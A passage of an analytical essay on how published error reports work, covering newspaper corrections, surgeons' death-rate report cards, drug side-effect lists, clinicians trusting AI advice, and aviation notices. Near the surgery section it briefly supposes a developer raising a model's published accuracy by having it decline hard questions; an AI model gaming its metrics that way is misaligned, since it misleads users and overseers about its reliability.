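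However, greater trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Explaining why corrections are valuable, like giving a general warning, doesn't help readers tell good articles from bad ones, but explaining what caused an error could. If a newspaper admits that it misread a table in a medical study, readers know to be careful with the other figures it took from that study. Most corrections don't include this information. Trusting News' *Be loud about mistakes and how you correct them* describes the industry's standard format as the corrected fact with little or no explanation of how the mistake happened.

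A source's reputation may also affect how much credibility it loses after a correction. *The differential consequences of correcting misinformation for high and low credibility sources* (Dobbs, Butler and Swire-Thompson, 2026) reports two experiments in which people read about a doctor or a politician who had given false information. Participants rated the source's credibility twice, and some saw a correction between the two ratings. They initially rated doctors as more credible than politicians. In the first experiment, the correction reduced doctors' credibility more than politicians', although it reduced belief in the false information equally for both.

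The second experiment gave everyone a correction and described the source as either honestly mistaken, deliberately inaccurate, or unsure whether the information was true. This time doctors and politicians lost about the same amount of credibility, so the first result may not be reliable. Deliberately inaccurate sources lost the most. Unsure sources seemed less credible even before the correction, so hedging also reduces credibility.

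If trusted sources do lose more trust, part of the reason may be that someone who already gives a source the lowest rating can't lower it any further. The same limit could help explain why corrections reduced trust in the CBC most among people with high trust in the media. The loss would still be a problem for a publisher, since its regular readers are probably the people who trust it most.

### The case for keeping quiet

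Readers get most of the benefit of a correction, while the publisher bears the loss of trust, so even a small loss can be a reason to stay silent. The CBC experiment allows a rough estimate of how strong that reason is. If no outsider notices the error, retracting it lowers trust by 0.11 points, and silence doesn't lower it at all. If an outsider does raise doubts, silence lowers trust by 0.06 points, while retracting lowers it by 0.14 or 0.17, depending on whether the CBC or the outsider speaks first. In both cases, the CBC loses less trust by staying silent. The difference between 0.14 and 0.17 could easily be chance, so the CBC did not lose measurably less trust by retracting before anyone had complained than by retracting afterwards.

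Freitag and colleagues therefore describe a conflict between the journalist's mission to inform the public and the organisation's interest in not admitting error. Their figures don't include the biggest risk of silence, which is that someone proves the story false and shows that the outlet knew. Readers might then see the error as deliberate, and deliberate inaccuracy did the most damage in Dobbs and colleagues' second experiment. But the risk has to be fairly large to make silence worse than a retraction. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, for example, exposure would have to do more than ten times as much damage as the retraction.

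Individual journalists have their own reasons to keep quiet about mistakes. The American Press Institute describes newsrooms with a culture of shame, where reporters hide mistakes for fear of discipline. But neglecting a complaint often has no consequences. Although the Washington Post promised in its policy that confessing error would enhance its credibility, Andy Alexander, then its ombudsman, discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them about five years old. Alexander also found that performance reviews didn't usually take corrections into account, as Maier recounts in Nieman Reports.

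An AI developer faces much the same choice. If it publishes its model's failures and a competitor publishes nothing, customers may conclude that the competitor's model is more reliable. As with newspapers, the number of errors a company admits can be a misleading measure of how many it makes.

### How little reaches the corrections column

Maier compared the errors in ten American daily newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the San Jose Mercury News, with the corrections they published. According to Jack Shafer's column in Slate, researchers clipped 3,600 locally written news stories from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections, leaving out sport, opinion and reviews. They took 400 stories from each of eight papers and 200 from each of the other two.

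They then surveyed one person named in each story who had first-hand knowledge of the events, asking whether the story was accurate. Mitchell Charnley used the same method in 1936 on 1,000 articles from three local papers and found errors in 46% of them, according to the European Journalism Observatory (2009). Maier counted only errors of objective fact, such as a wrong age or job title, and left out complaints about emphasis or fairness.

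About 69% of the people surveyed replied. They reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories that received a reply. The papers had published corrections for 23 of those 1,220 stories (1.9%), and no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. The European Journalism Observatory reports that 98% of all errors remained uncorrected, but 98% is the share of flawed stories that went uncorrected. If each correction fixed a single error, the papers corrected fewer than 1% of the errors.

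Some of those 2,615 reported errors may not have been real, because Maier relied on the people in the stories, who can misremember events or dispute a true fact that embarrasses them. People with a complaint may also have been more likely to reply. If everyone who ignored the survey had been satisfied, the share of flawed stories would drop from about half to 34%. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* points out that some mistakes were also beyond the paper's control, such as when another source gave it bad information.

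The method also misses errors. Each person could judge only the parts of the story they knew about, so a mistake about somebody else would often have gone unnoticed. The true number of flawed stories may have been higher or lower than 1,220.

Even if nine in ten of the stories that people complained about were accurate, and all 23 corrections were among the flawed ones, the papers would have corrected only 23 of 122 flawed stories, or 19%. Many of the errors were too trivial to need a correction, though, so the 1.9% figure doesn't measure how often the papers failed to correct important errors.

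Papers can't correct errors they don't know about, and only about one in ten people who noticed an error told the paper. Some of those who didn't thought a correction would do little good, and others feared reprisals in print. People said they had complained about 130 stories, and the papers corrected four of them (3%). The papers may have checked some of these complaints and found that the story was right, which Maier's method can't detect. Even so, the rate is hard to reconcile with surveys in which most American editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

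Craig Silverman, a journalist who wrote about press errors, found that news organisations often "scrub" a mistaken story from their websites without explanation. Readers who had already seen the story are not told that it was false, and the error does not appear in the corrections log.

### Reading a long corrections log

The number of entries in a corrections log depends on three things:

*entries* = *errors made* × *share of errors detected* × *share of detected errors published*

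Readers of a corrections log see only the number of entries. When it goes up, the publisher may be making more mistakes, looking harder for them, or admitting more of those it finds. If only about 2% of flawed stories lead to a correction, even a small improvement in finding or admitting errors can make the log much longer.

In 2008, the American broadcaster National Public Radio (NPR) adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting its mistakes. By its own account, its corrections page then gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The monthly rate of corrections rose more than twentyfold, too sharply for a decline in NPR's journalism to explain, so nearly all of the increase must have come from NPR looking harder for mistakes and admitting more of them.

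The New York Times is a less certain case. It published an average of one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. In 2007 its public editor, Clark Hoyt, complained that the paper's misspelling of names was a "cancer" that seemed to be getting worse. The Times had corrected 269 misspelled names that year by early August. Shafer argued that the corrections were a sign of rigour, because the paper now invited complaints by e-mail and through a free telephone number. He is probably right about much of the increase, but we can't tell from the number of corrections whether the Times was also making more mistakes.

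The same reasoning applies when readers compare publishers. Suppose a careful newspaper makes serious errors in 1% of its stories and corrects 20% of those errors, while a careless one makes serious errors in 5% and corrects 2%. For every 10,000 stories, the careful newspaper makes 100 errors and publishes 20 corrections, while the careless one makes 500 errors and publishes 10 corrections. A reader who chose the newspaper with the shorter list of corrections would get five times as many errors.

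This also complicates the earlier conclusion that a correction should lower a reader's trust. If she knew that careful papers correct so many more of their errors, a correction would be evidence that she was reading a careful one. If she had first thought the paper equally likely to be careful or careless, she should now think it twice as likely to be careful, and the share of stories she expects to be wrong should fall from 3% to about 2.3%. Whether a correction should raise or lower her trust in a publisher depends on how far publishers that make fewer errors also correct a larger share of them. Maier's audit doesn't establish that they do, so a reader can conclude from a long log alone only that it may reflect diligence.

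A corrections log can also mislead readers about the kinds of error a paper makes. An error is more likely to be listed if somebody complains, the paper can check the complaint easily, and the correction isn't too embarrassing. A misspelled name meets all three conditions, but a misleading account of a court case may meet none, particularly if the people who understood the case are afraid of annoying the reporter. Readers who used the Times's corrections to find its weak points might look for misspellings and miss more serious problems. They might also assume that a story without a correction is sound, just as readers put extra trust in false headlines that lacked a warning.

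To find out what a log leaves out, someone has to check a random sample of the publisher's output, including items that nobody has complained about. Maier did this for newspapers by surveying the people in the stories. An AI developer whose error log comes mainly from user complaints could check a random sample of the model's answers and publish the share of the errors found there that were already in the log. If that share were 2%, users would know that a short log is only weak evidence that the model makes few errors.

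## Medicine: surgeons' published death rates and long lists of side effects

A newspaper's corrections log leaves out errors that nobody reports. Surgical deaths are harder to overlook, because a state can count every patient who dies in hospital after an operation. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. New York added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons the same year.

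Surgeons' published death rates, called report cards, are error-rate reports, although many of the deaths they count were nobody's fault. Averages are most useful for choosing between providers, so report cards should help patients choose a surgeon, but hardly any patients used them. Some surgeons also seem to have improved their figures by avoiding the sickest patients. Drug labels are closer to known-failure lists, and many have become so long that readers struggle to find the entries that matter.

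### Adjusting for how sick the patients were

A surgeon who takes very sick patients will lose more of them than an equally good surgeon who takes easy cases. Report cards correct for this with **risk adjustment**. Analysts use the records of past patients to estimate each new patient's chance of dying, based on facts such as age and other illnesses. The sum of these chances is the number of deaths to expect among a surgeon's patients. In a common version of the method,

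*risk-adjusted rate* = (*actual deaths* / *expected deaths*) × *state average death rate*

Here are invented figures for two surgeons in a state where 3% of bypass patients die:

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 1% risk | 180 | 100 |
| Patients with a 10% risk | 20 | 100 |
| Expected deaths | 3.8 | 11 |
| Actual deaths | 4 | 8 |
| Raw death rate | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Risk-adjusted rate | 3.2% | 2.2% |

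Surgeon B's patients die twice as often as Surgeon A's, but B loses fewer patients than an average surgeon would with the same cases. Anyone who compared only their raw death rates would choose the wrong surgeon.

Even adjusted rates depend a lot on luck when a surgeon has few patients. Pennsylvania grades surgeons who performed at least 30 bypass operations in the period covered, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, a 2021 study. An average surgeon with 30 patients, each at a 3% risk of dying, has a 40% chance of losing none of them and a 23% chance of losing two or more, a death rate over twice the state average. Pennsylvania limits this problem by reporting only whether a surgeon's death rate was higher than, lower than, or about as expected.

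### Patients' choices

Report cards may help patients choose better surgeons. Hospitals and surgeons may also improve because their results are public, which would help even people who have never heard of the ratings.

Bypass patients seem to have made little use of published death rates when choosing a hospital or surgeon. *Use of Public Performance Reports* (Schneider and Epstein, 1998) describes a 1996 telephone survey of 474 people who had had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania within the past year. The state had been publishing its guide to these rates since 1992, but only 93 of them (20%) had heard of it, and only 56 (12%) had known about it before their operation. Of those 56 patients, 18 said they knew their hospital's rating and seven said they knew their surgeon's. Eleven said the ratings had a moderate or major influence on their decision, and only four could state a rating correctly.

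So fewer than 1% of these patients both knew a rating correctly and had used it. The survey may have missed some people who did, because it covered only four hospitals and relied on memories up to a year old. But even if it missed two out of three, the true share would be under 3%.

Most of the loss happened at the first step, because patients didn't know the guide existed. When the interviewers described it, 56% of patients were interested in seeing a copy, and 58% said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if theirs had a higher death rate than expected. That choice was hypothetical, and the real one was harder because patients often had little time to decide and knew of few other hospitals within reach.

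Cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, were much better informed. *Public release of hospital quality data for referral practices in Germany* cites an earlier survey by Schneider and Epstein, which found that 82% of cardiologists knew about Pennsylvania's guide. But *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) cites a 1996 survey in which New York's cardiologists said the report cards had little effect on their referral recommendations.

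Studies of where patients went have found mixed effects from published death rates. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes a study in which a higher death rate gave a New York surgeon 7% to 8% lower odds of being chosen. A Pennsylvania study in the same review found no measurable change in referrals to surgeons with either low or high death rates. The review also describes New York research in which insurers were less likely to sign contracts with surgeons who had worse ratings. The figures may be more useful to insurers than to someone who needs surgery next week, because an insurer has time to study them and can make one decision for thousands of patients.

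People who do use ratings may also focus on the wrong ones. In a Michigan experiment covered by the review, people encouraged to consult a quality report chose family doctors with higher patient-satisfaction scores, but not doctors with better clinical quality overall.

More recent evidence suggests that ratings matter more when patients have time and alternatives. *Association Between Hospital Performance Metrics and Market Share*, from 2021, found that American hospitals with better scores had a larger share of hip and knee replacements and, to a lesser extent, of heart attack patients. It found no such link for bypass surgery, which fewer hospitals offer. The associations were modest, and the scores may not have attracted the patients, since a hospital with a good reputation could have both high scores and many patients even if nobody read the scores.

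### Better surgery or easier patients

The other route, improvement by hospitals and surgeons, doesn't depend on patients reading anything. Surgeons read their own ratings, but they can improve them by choosing different patients as well as by operating better.

Risk adjustment prevents this only if the analysts know as much about the patients as the surgeons do. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?* that analysts usually know less. The records may show that a patient has diabetes, for example, but not how severe it is.

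A surgeon of average skill might have 100 patients whose records suggest a 10% risk of dying in surgery, but be able to tell that half of them really have a 5% risk and the other half a 15% risk. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 10 deaths, as the analysts predict. If she turns away the sicker half, she can expect 2.5 deaths where the analysts predict 5, so her risk-adjusted rate falls to half the state average even though she is no better at surgery.

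The patients she turned away may be much worse off. If they have a 25% chance of dying without the operation, 12.5 of them can be expected to die, instead of 7.5 with it. Expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 10 to 15, while her published death rate falls from 10% to 5%.

Surgeons may avoid risky patients even when the risk adjustment is right on average, because results vary more among such patients and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass patients. In the same research, 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

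Dranove and colleagues used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured illness mainly by the dollar value of the hospital care a patient had needed in the year before. By this measure, bypass patients in the two report-card states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not.

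Dranove and colleagues followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals can't easily choose their emergency patients. The group included people who didn't have surgery, and so included patients whom surgeons avoided. After the report cards appeared, more of the healthier heart attack patients had bypass surgery, with a slight benefit to their health. Among the sicker patients, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.4 points. Hospital spending increased for both groups.

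The report cards also seem to have improved the match between patients and hospitals, since teaching hospitals treated more of the severely ill. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

This contradicted earlier research on New York by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), which credited the report cards with large improvements in care. Those studies looked only at patients who had bypass surgery. When Dranove and colleagues limited their analysis to the same group, they also found an apparent improvement, with deaths within a year falling by about one percentage point. They attributed this drop to surgeons choosing healthier patients.

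Defenders of the report cards can reply that some hospitals improved. Dranove and colleagues mention research on poorly rated hospitals that changed how they treated patients, and they acknowledge anecdotal evidence of better care. Deaths could fall partly because surgery improved and partly because the cases were easier, so evidence that surgeons chose healthier patients doesn't rule out better surgery.

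The estimated harm to sicker patients is also surprisingly large. In the main analysis, their rate of bypass surgery barely changed, and about 1.6 fewer in every 100 had angioplasty, a procedure that opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. About 2.1 more in every 100 returned with heart failure, so each missed angioplasty would have to explain more than one extra return. Dranove and colleagues think delays and other changes in care, which they couldn't observe, added to the harm. Their estimates are more consistent with each other when they compare New York and Pennsylvania only with three neighbouring states. Sicker patients then had about 3 fewer procedures per 100 and 1.5 more returns with heart failure.

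The evidence that surgeons selected healthier patients is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much harm this did. The study also covers at most the first four years of publication. In the longer run, weak surgeons may stop doing bypass operations and others may improve. Dranove and colleagues say these gains could outweigh the early harm.

Cochrane's *Can the public release of performance data in health care*, a 2018 review of 12 studies from several countries, concludes that publishing performance data may make little or no difference to patients' choices or to providers' decisions and performance, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes. The reviewers had low certainty in all these findings, and only one study, of 82 providers, measured performance directly.

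If outcomes really improve while patients keep choosing as before, hospitals are probably responding to their own figures. But studies that follow only the people treated could show the same pattern if hospitals were treating lower-risk patients. The Cochrane reviewers found no evidence either way about adverse effects.

Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, rather than only those who had an operation, so that turning a patient away can't improve the figures. It would also make sense for an AI model's published accuracy to cover the questions it declines, since a developer could otherwise raise the figure by having the model decline difficult ones.

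### Side effects by the hundred

A drug label lists *adverse events*, the harmful or unpleasant things that may happen to people who take the drug. In a study published in 2011, Jon Duke and colleagues used software to count the adverse events on 5,602 American labels they had downloaded in 2009. As Psychiatric News reported, the median label listed 49 different events and the average was about 70. Eighty-four labels listed more than 300, and the longest listed 525. The 200 most commonly dispensed drugs had longer lists than the rest, so the labels that most people might read were among the hardest to use.

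The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already issued rules and guidance in 2006 meant to discourage exhaustive lists that include even rare and minor events. The rules clearly didn't make labels short. Duke and colleagues found that labels in the new format listed more events than the others, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy. This doesn't prove that the new format made labels longer, because newer drugs have longer lists in any case and may also have been more likely to use the new format. The median was 63 events for drugs approved in the decade before the study and 43 for those from the 1960s.

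Fear of lawsuits is one reason for long lists. In a National Academies chapter on drug interactions, Dr. Staffa describes the worry that anyone who fails to list every theoretical interaction will "be held liable for missing something down the road". A company may be sued over a missing entry, but adding an unnecessary one costs it almost nothing. The extra entry does hurt readers, because it makes the others harder to find.

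Suppose a drug label has five entries that matter to a particular patient, scattered at random through the list, and she reads ten entries before giving up. If the list has 49 entries, she can expect to see about one of the five. If it has 525, she has a roughly 90% chance of seeing none. Pilots have a similar problem with the notices they receive before a flight.

The FDA's guidance recommends listing the most frequent adverse events first, then those that made people stop taking the drug, then rarer but serious ones. This is better than a random order, but someone who stops reading early could still miss a rare event that might kill her. The guidance also recommends leaving out events that are just as common among people taking a placebo. Two pharmacists, Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo, noted in a commentary on Duke's study that nobody knew how closely labels followed this advice,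 since it isn't legally binding.

*Using change detection to objectively evaluate whether novel over-the-counter drug labels*, a 2021 study of label design, cites research in which few shoppers paid attention to the warnings on over-the-counter medicines and many looked only at the front of the package.

Prescribers do seem to respond to a single prominent warning. The FDA puts its most serious warnings in a box near the top of the label. *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* (2025) cites a study in which American use of febuxostat, a gout drug, fell significantly after the FDA added such a box. The fall suggests doctors noticed the warning, but we can't tell from total use whether they stopped prescribing the drug to the patients most at risk or became more cautious with everyone.

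### Replacing the list with a table

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School designed a shorter format called the **drug facts box**, a table modelled on the nutrition panel on packaged food. It shows a drug's benefits and most frequent side effects by comparing what happened in trials to people who took the drug and people who didn't.

The comparison with people who didn't take the drug is important because people get headaches and colds with or without it. If 12% of people on a drug have headaches, a label may list headache as an adverse event. But if 11% of people on a placebo also have them, the drug probably causes headaches in only about one person in 100. An ordinary list that leaves out the placebo figure may lead readers to blame the drug for all the headaches.

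Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes two randomised trials of the box that the Dartmouth group ran in 2009. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with real trial data but invented names. Some also saw facts boxes, and the rest saw the standard summary of risks and side effects. Of those who saw the boxes, 70% recognised that one drug was much more effective than the other, compared with 8% of those who saw the standard summary.

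The other trial used drugs for preventing heart disease. With the box, 72% of participants correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% without it. Of those without the box, 65% thought the benefit was at least ten times as large as it was.

These differences are enormous partly because the box contained the answer, while the standard material gave no data on how well the drugs worked. The trials show that people can read a well-made table and that ordinary drug advertising leaves them badly misinformed. Wiencke adds that people with the boxes better understood how likely and how severe the side effects were. The trials didn't follow patients at home, so they don't show whether someone who had seen a box would recognise a side effect weeks later and call her doctor.

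An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended requiring the boxes, but the problem they were meant to solve remains. In *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), including Woloshin, describe American drug information as complex and fragmented, and blame poor communication for patients overestimating benefits and underestimating harms. They argue that information for doctors should be short enough to use in a consultation and should include what nobody yet knows about a drug, which long lists of side effects easily leave out. They also recommend testing messages on the people who will use them, because even simple wording can fail to convey the important point.

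### Telling clinicians about an AI's errors

Clinicians now also have to decide when to believe AI tools. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that they often can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones and that they made considerably worse decisions when the AI was wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35.4% of the time.

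Much depended on whether the model's answer came with a supporting citation:

| | Adopted correct advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

Physicians were about four times as likely to adopt correct advice as wrong advice when it had no citation, but only 1.2 times as likely when it had one. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change. The physicians in this experiment received no error list, but "a citation doesn't mean the answer is right" still looks like a promising entry for one, because it contradicts what physicians seem to assume and they can easily see when it applies.

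Asking clinicians to consider whether the AI is right doesn't seem to be enough for them to know when to trust it. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, from 2024, split 20 Japanese physicians into two groups and had one group judge whether to trust the AI in each case. That group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the other 46%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. The first group's judgements about trust were correct in 61.5% of cases. Its physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when those judgements were right and 20.8% when they were wrong, so knowing when to trust the AI may be valuable.

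Warning people that the AI makes errors may make them more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 experiment that wasn't specifically about clinicians, 93% of people who were warned later said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of people who weren't warned. But people who already know there were errors may be more willing to say they noticed them. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

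*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 experiment, came closer to testing an error-rate report on clinicians. Researchers showed clinicians an AI tool for judging remotely whether a patient had strep throat. One version displayed figures on the tool's performance. Clinicians gave this version an average trust rating of 4.65, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a short checklist that doctors already used for the same purpose.

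Clinicians may have trusted the AI with performance figures less than the checklist because the checklist was familiar, rather than because the figures lowered their trust. The researchers found no significant differences in trust between the different versions of the AI. Trust ratings also don't show whether clinicians rejected more of the tool's wrong advice.

Researchers still measure clinicians' attitudes in this way. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a 2026 study, varied how much physicians learned about an imaginary AI tool and asked how confident they were in it and how effective they thought it was. The researchers expected more information to increase both. But a good description of a tool with serious weaknesses should make physicians less confident in the cases where the tool tends to fail.

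## Aviation: a runway notice, the 737 MAX bulletin and simulator experiments

Airline pilots, unlike most people who use an AI, have to read warnings about known problems. Before a flight, they receive notices about anything unusual along the route, such as a closed runway or a broken beacon. If a type of aircraft has a dangerous fault, its manufacturer and the regulator tell pilots how to handle it. Both kinds of message work like published error lists, but trained pilots sometimes overlook an entry, or recognise the right one and still can't save the aircraft.

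### A closed runway in San Francisco

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 came in to land at San Francisco with 140 people on board. The controller had cleared it for runway 28R, but the pilots lined up with taxiway C, parallel to the runway, where four airliners were waiting to take off. Their Airbus flew over the first at 100 feet above the ground and over the second at about 60 feet before it began to climb. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018) that the Airbus passed 10 to 20 feet above the second airliner.

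Runway 28R has a parallel runway, 28L, on its left and taxiway C on its right. The airport had closed 28L at 11 p.m. for construction. The pilots expected both runways to be open, so they looked for two and aimed for the one on the right. With 28L dark, they mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. The wingtip lights of the waiting aircraft looked partly like runway edge lights. The first officer had landed there two nights earlier, about 18 minutes before that night's closure, so he had recently seen the airport with both runways open.

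The pilots had two chances to learn about the closure. The first was the flight release, a 27-page package of documents they received before departure. The notice was on page 8, the second page of notices. The words for "runway" and "closed" were in bold, and a red label marked the notice as new, but the heading showing that it applied to the destination was on the previous page. The NTSB concluded that the bold type and label didn't make up for the notice's position. People tend to remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, which psychologists call the serial position effect.

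The pilots had a second chance to learn of the runway closure about 35 minutes before the incident, when they requested the airport's latest information. The message was 14 unbroken lines of capital letters in a single font, with the closure at the end of the eighth line and the start of the ninth. The pilots hadn't yet begun their descent, so they were probably not too busy to read it. Both remembered reviewing the message, but neither remembered the closure.

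The first officer couldn't recall reading the notice in the flight release either. The captain said he had seen it. In a second interview, he added that the two of them had discussed the closure at the gate but hadn't treated it as important, because he expected to land before the runway closed. Even on schedule, they would have landed three minutes after the closure, and they took off 49 minutes late. The captain's second account differed from what both pilots had said in their first interviews. If that account is true, the layout of the flight release didn't stop him from finding the notice, and his mistake was to dismiss it and not reconsider when the flight left late.

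We don't know whether the first officer overlooked the notice or read it and forgot, because newer sound had overwritten the cockpit voice recording, which might have shown what the pilots discussed. The captain reported the event to the airline about 16 hours afterwards, and the dispatcher who took the call thought it sounded "innocuous". The aircraft flew for about 40 more hours before senior managers realised how serious the incident had been.

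The pilots also had to work out for themselves why the notice mattered. It concerned 28L, and they were going to land on 28R, so a pilot could understand it perfectly and still decide that it was a problem for other crews. The danger was indirect, because only one runway would be lit and the surface to its right would be a taxiway full of aircraft. A notice that explained this would have been easier to apply, but somebody would have had to foresee the mistake to write it, and the controller on duty had never seen an aircraft line up with taxiway C.

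The pilots also missed an instruction on their approach chart to tune a radio aid that shows whether an aircraft is in line with its runway. Tuning it could have protected them even if they had forgotten the closure. The instruction was in the middle of a paragraph on the chart's second page. This was the only approach in Air Canada's Airbus A320 database that required pilots to tune the aid by hand. The first officer didn't do so, and the captain, who was supposed to check his work, didn't notice. A Delta crew who landed about four minutes earlier also found the runway hard to identify, but they were using their navigation system to line up with it and landed normally.

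The NTSB blamed the incident on the pilots' ineffective review of the notices, which left them unaware of the closure. It listed Air Canada's poor presentation of the information as a contributing cause, along with the untuned radio aid, the pilots' expectations, poor coordination between them, and fatigue. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, and it was almost three in the morning in Toronto, where the flight began. Given these other causes, even a much clearer notice might have failed.

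We also can't tell from one incident how often notices fail. Investigators write reports about flights that go wrong, not about crews who read a notice and landed safely. The NTSB searched a national database of voluntary safety reports and found several in which pilots had strayed from their assigned altitude or course and mentioned the formatting of flight information as part of the problem. So the Air Canada crew's trouble was not unique, but to estimate a failure rate we would need to know how many crews used similar documents without trouble.

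### Protection that doesn't depend on memory

After the investigation, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a group of experts on how people use equipment and information. The group would review how pilots receive flight information, publish guidance on how to organise and prioritise it, and work with airlines to put the guidance into practice. This addresses the layout of the notices, but it would help less with a captain who reads a notice and wrongly decides it doesn't affect him.

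The notice system has improved slowly. It broke down in January 2023, and the FAA briefly halted departures nationwide. In 2025 the FAA began moving users to a replacement, and it planned to finish in 2026. A more reliable system makes notices more likely to arrive, but pilots still have to find the relevant ones.

Several of the NTSB's other recommendations would protect pilots who had never read the notice. One was to make closed runways easier to see. A large flashing white X marked the end of 28L that night, but it faced aircraft approaching 28L, and neither the Air Canada crew nor the Delta crew saw it. Another was to equip aircraft with an alarm that warns pilots when they aren't lined up with a runway. Honeywell, which makes such a system, ran a simulation for the investigators using data from the flight. According to the simulation, a voice would have called out "Caution Taxiway"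 when the aircraft was at 235 feet, while the pilots broke off the landing at 89 feet.

Like the descriptions in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, that alarm appears only when it applies, but it is hard to build a system that recognises the situation reliably. After a Boeing 767 landed on a taxiway in Atlanta in 2009, the NTSB asked the FAA to find out whether the equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground could warn controllers about such landings. The FAA declined in 2011 because it expected the change to cause more false alarms and make the equipment worse at predicting a more likely danger, landings on occupied or closed runways. In tests in Seattle in February 2018, more than eight years after the Atlanta landing, the equipment raised the alarm in time for controllers to respond and false alarms were negligible, which dispelled most of this concern.

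The FAA also removed the situation that had confused the crew. It no longer allows pilots to approach San Francisco by sight at night when the adjacent parallel runway is closed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Finds Lessons In Near-Disaster At SFO*. Air Canada now has its pilots fly this approach on instruments. A crew that forgets the closure should still have guidance to the right runway.

### The 737 MAX bulletin

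On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. Investigators found that one of its angle-of-attack sensors had been sending false readings. These sensors measure the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft can fall.

Boeing sent operators a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day (AINonline, 2018). The FAA warned in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) that a falsely high reading from a single sensor could make the flight control system repeatedly push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this adjustment trim. The FAA said the crew might have difficulty controlling the aircraft, lose a lot of height and possibly hit the ground.

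This was an unusually good entry in a known-failure list. It named the trigger, the symptom and the danger, and included a procedure to follow. It was also compulsory. According to AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max*, operators had three days to add the procedure to their manuals, although the aircraft could keep flying.

Neither the bulletin nor the directive named the software behind the commands, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing hadn't explained MCAS in the pilots' manual, and didn't describe it to airlines by name until a few days after the directive. Pilots could follow the procedure without knowing the software's name. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But with a fuller explanation, pilots would have known when to expect the problem, since MCAS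 acted only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted.

The second crash, on 10 March 2019, tested the warning. A sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 began to give false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The first officer called for the electric trim to be cut off, and the pilots switched it off, as the procedure required. By then the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down. The engines were still near take-off power, and at such high speed the manual trim wheel is very hard to turn, so the pilots couldn't trim the aircraft with it. They then appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

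Ethiopia's investigators blamed the repeated commands from MCAS and criticised the information and training pilots had received. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part, but they thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew managed the engines and trim. The Americans argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures properly.

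On either view, the crew got further through the steps than the Air Canada pilots did. They recognised a failure that they had probably only read about and took the central action on the list within minutes of take-off, but they had trouble with the details. The procedure included a note that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the controls before cutting it off, but didn't require this. A pilot who remembers to use the cutoff switches may easily forget the note when several alarms are going off at once.

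For this crew, then, naming MCAS might have made less difference than practising the failure in a simulator, where they could have learned to control the speed and trim the aircraft before using the switches. Better disclosure before the Lion Air crash, however, could have mattered more, because that crew had no directive describing what they were facing. It could also have led airlines and regulators to question a design that relied on one sensor.

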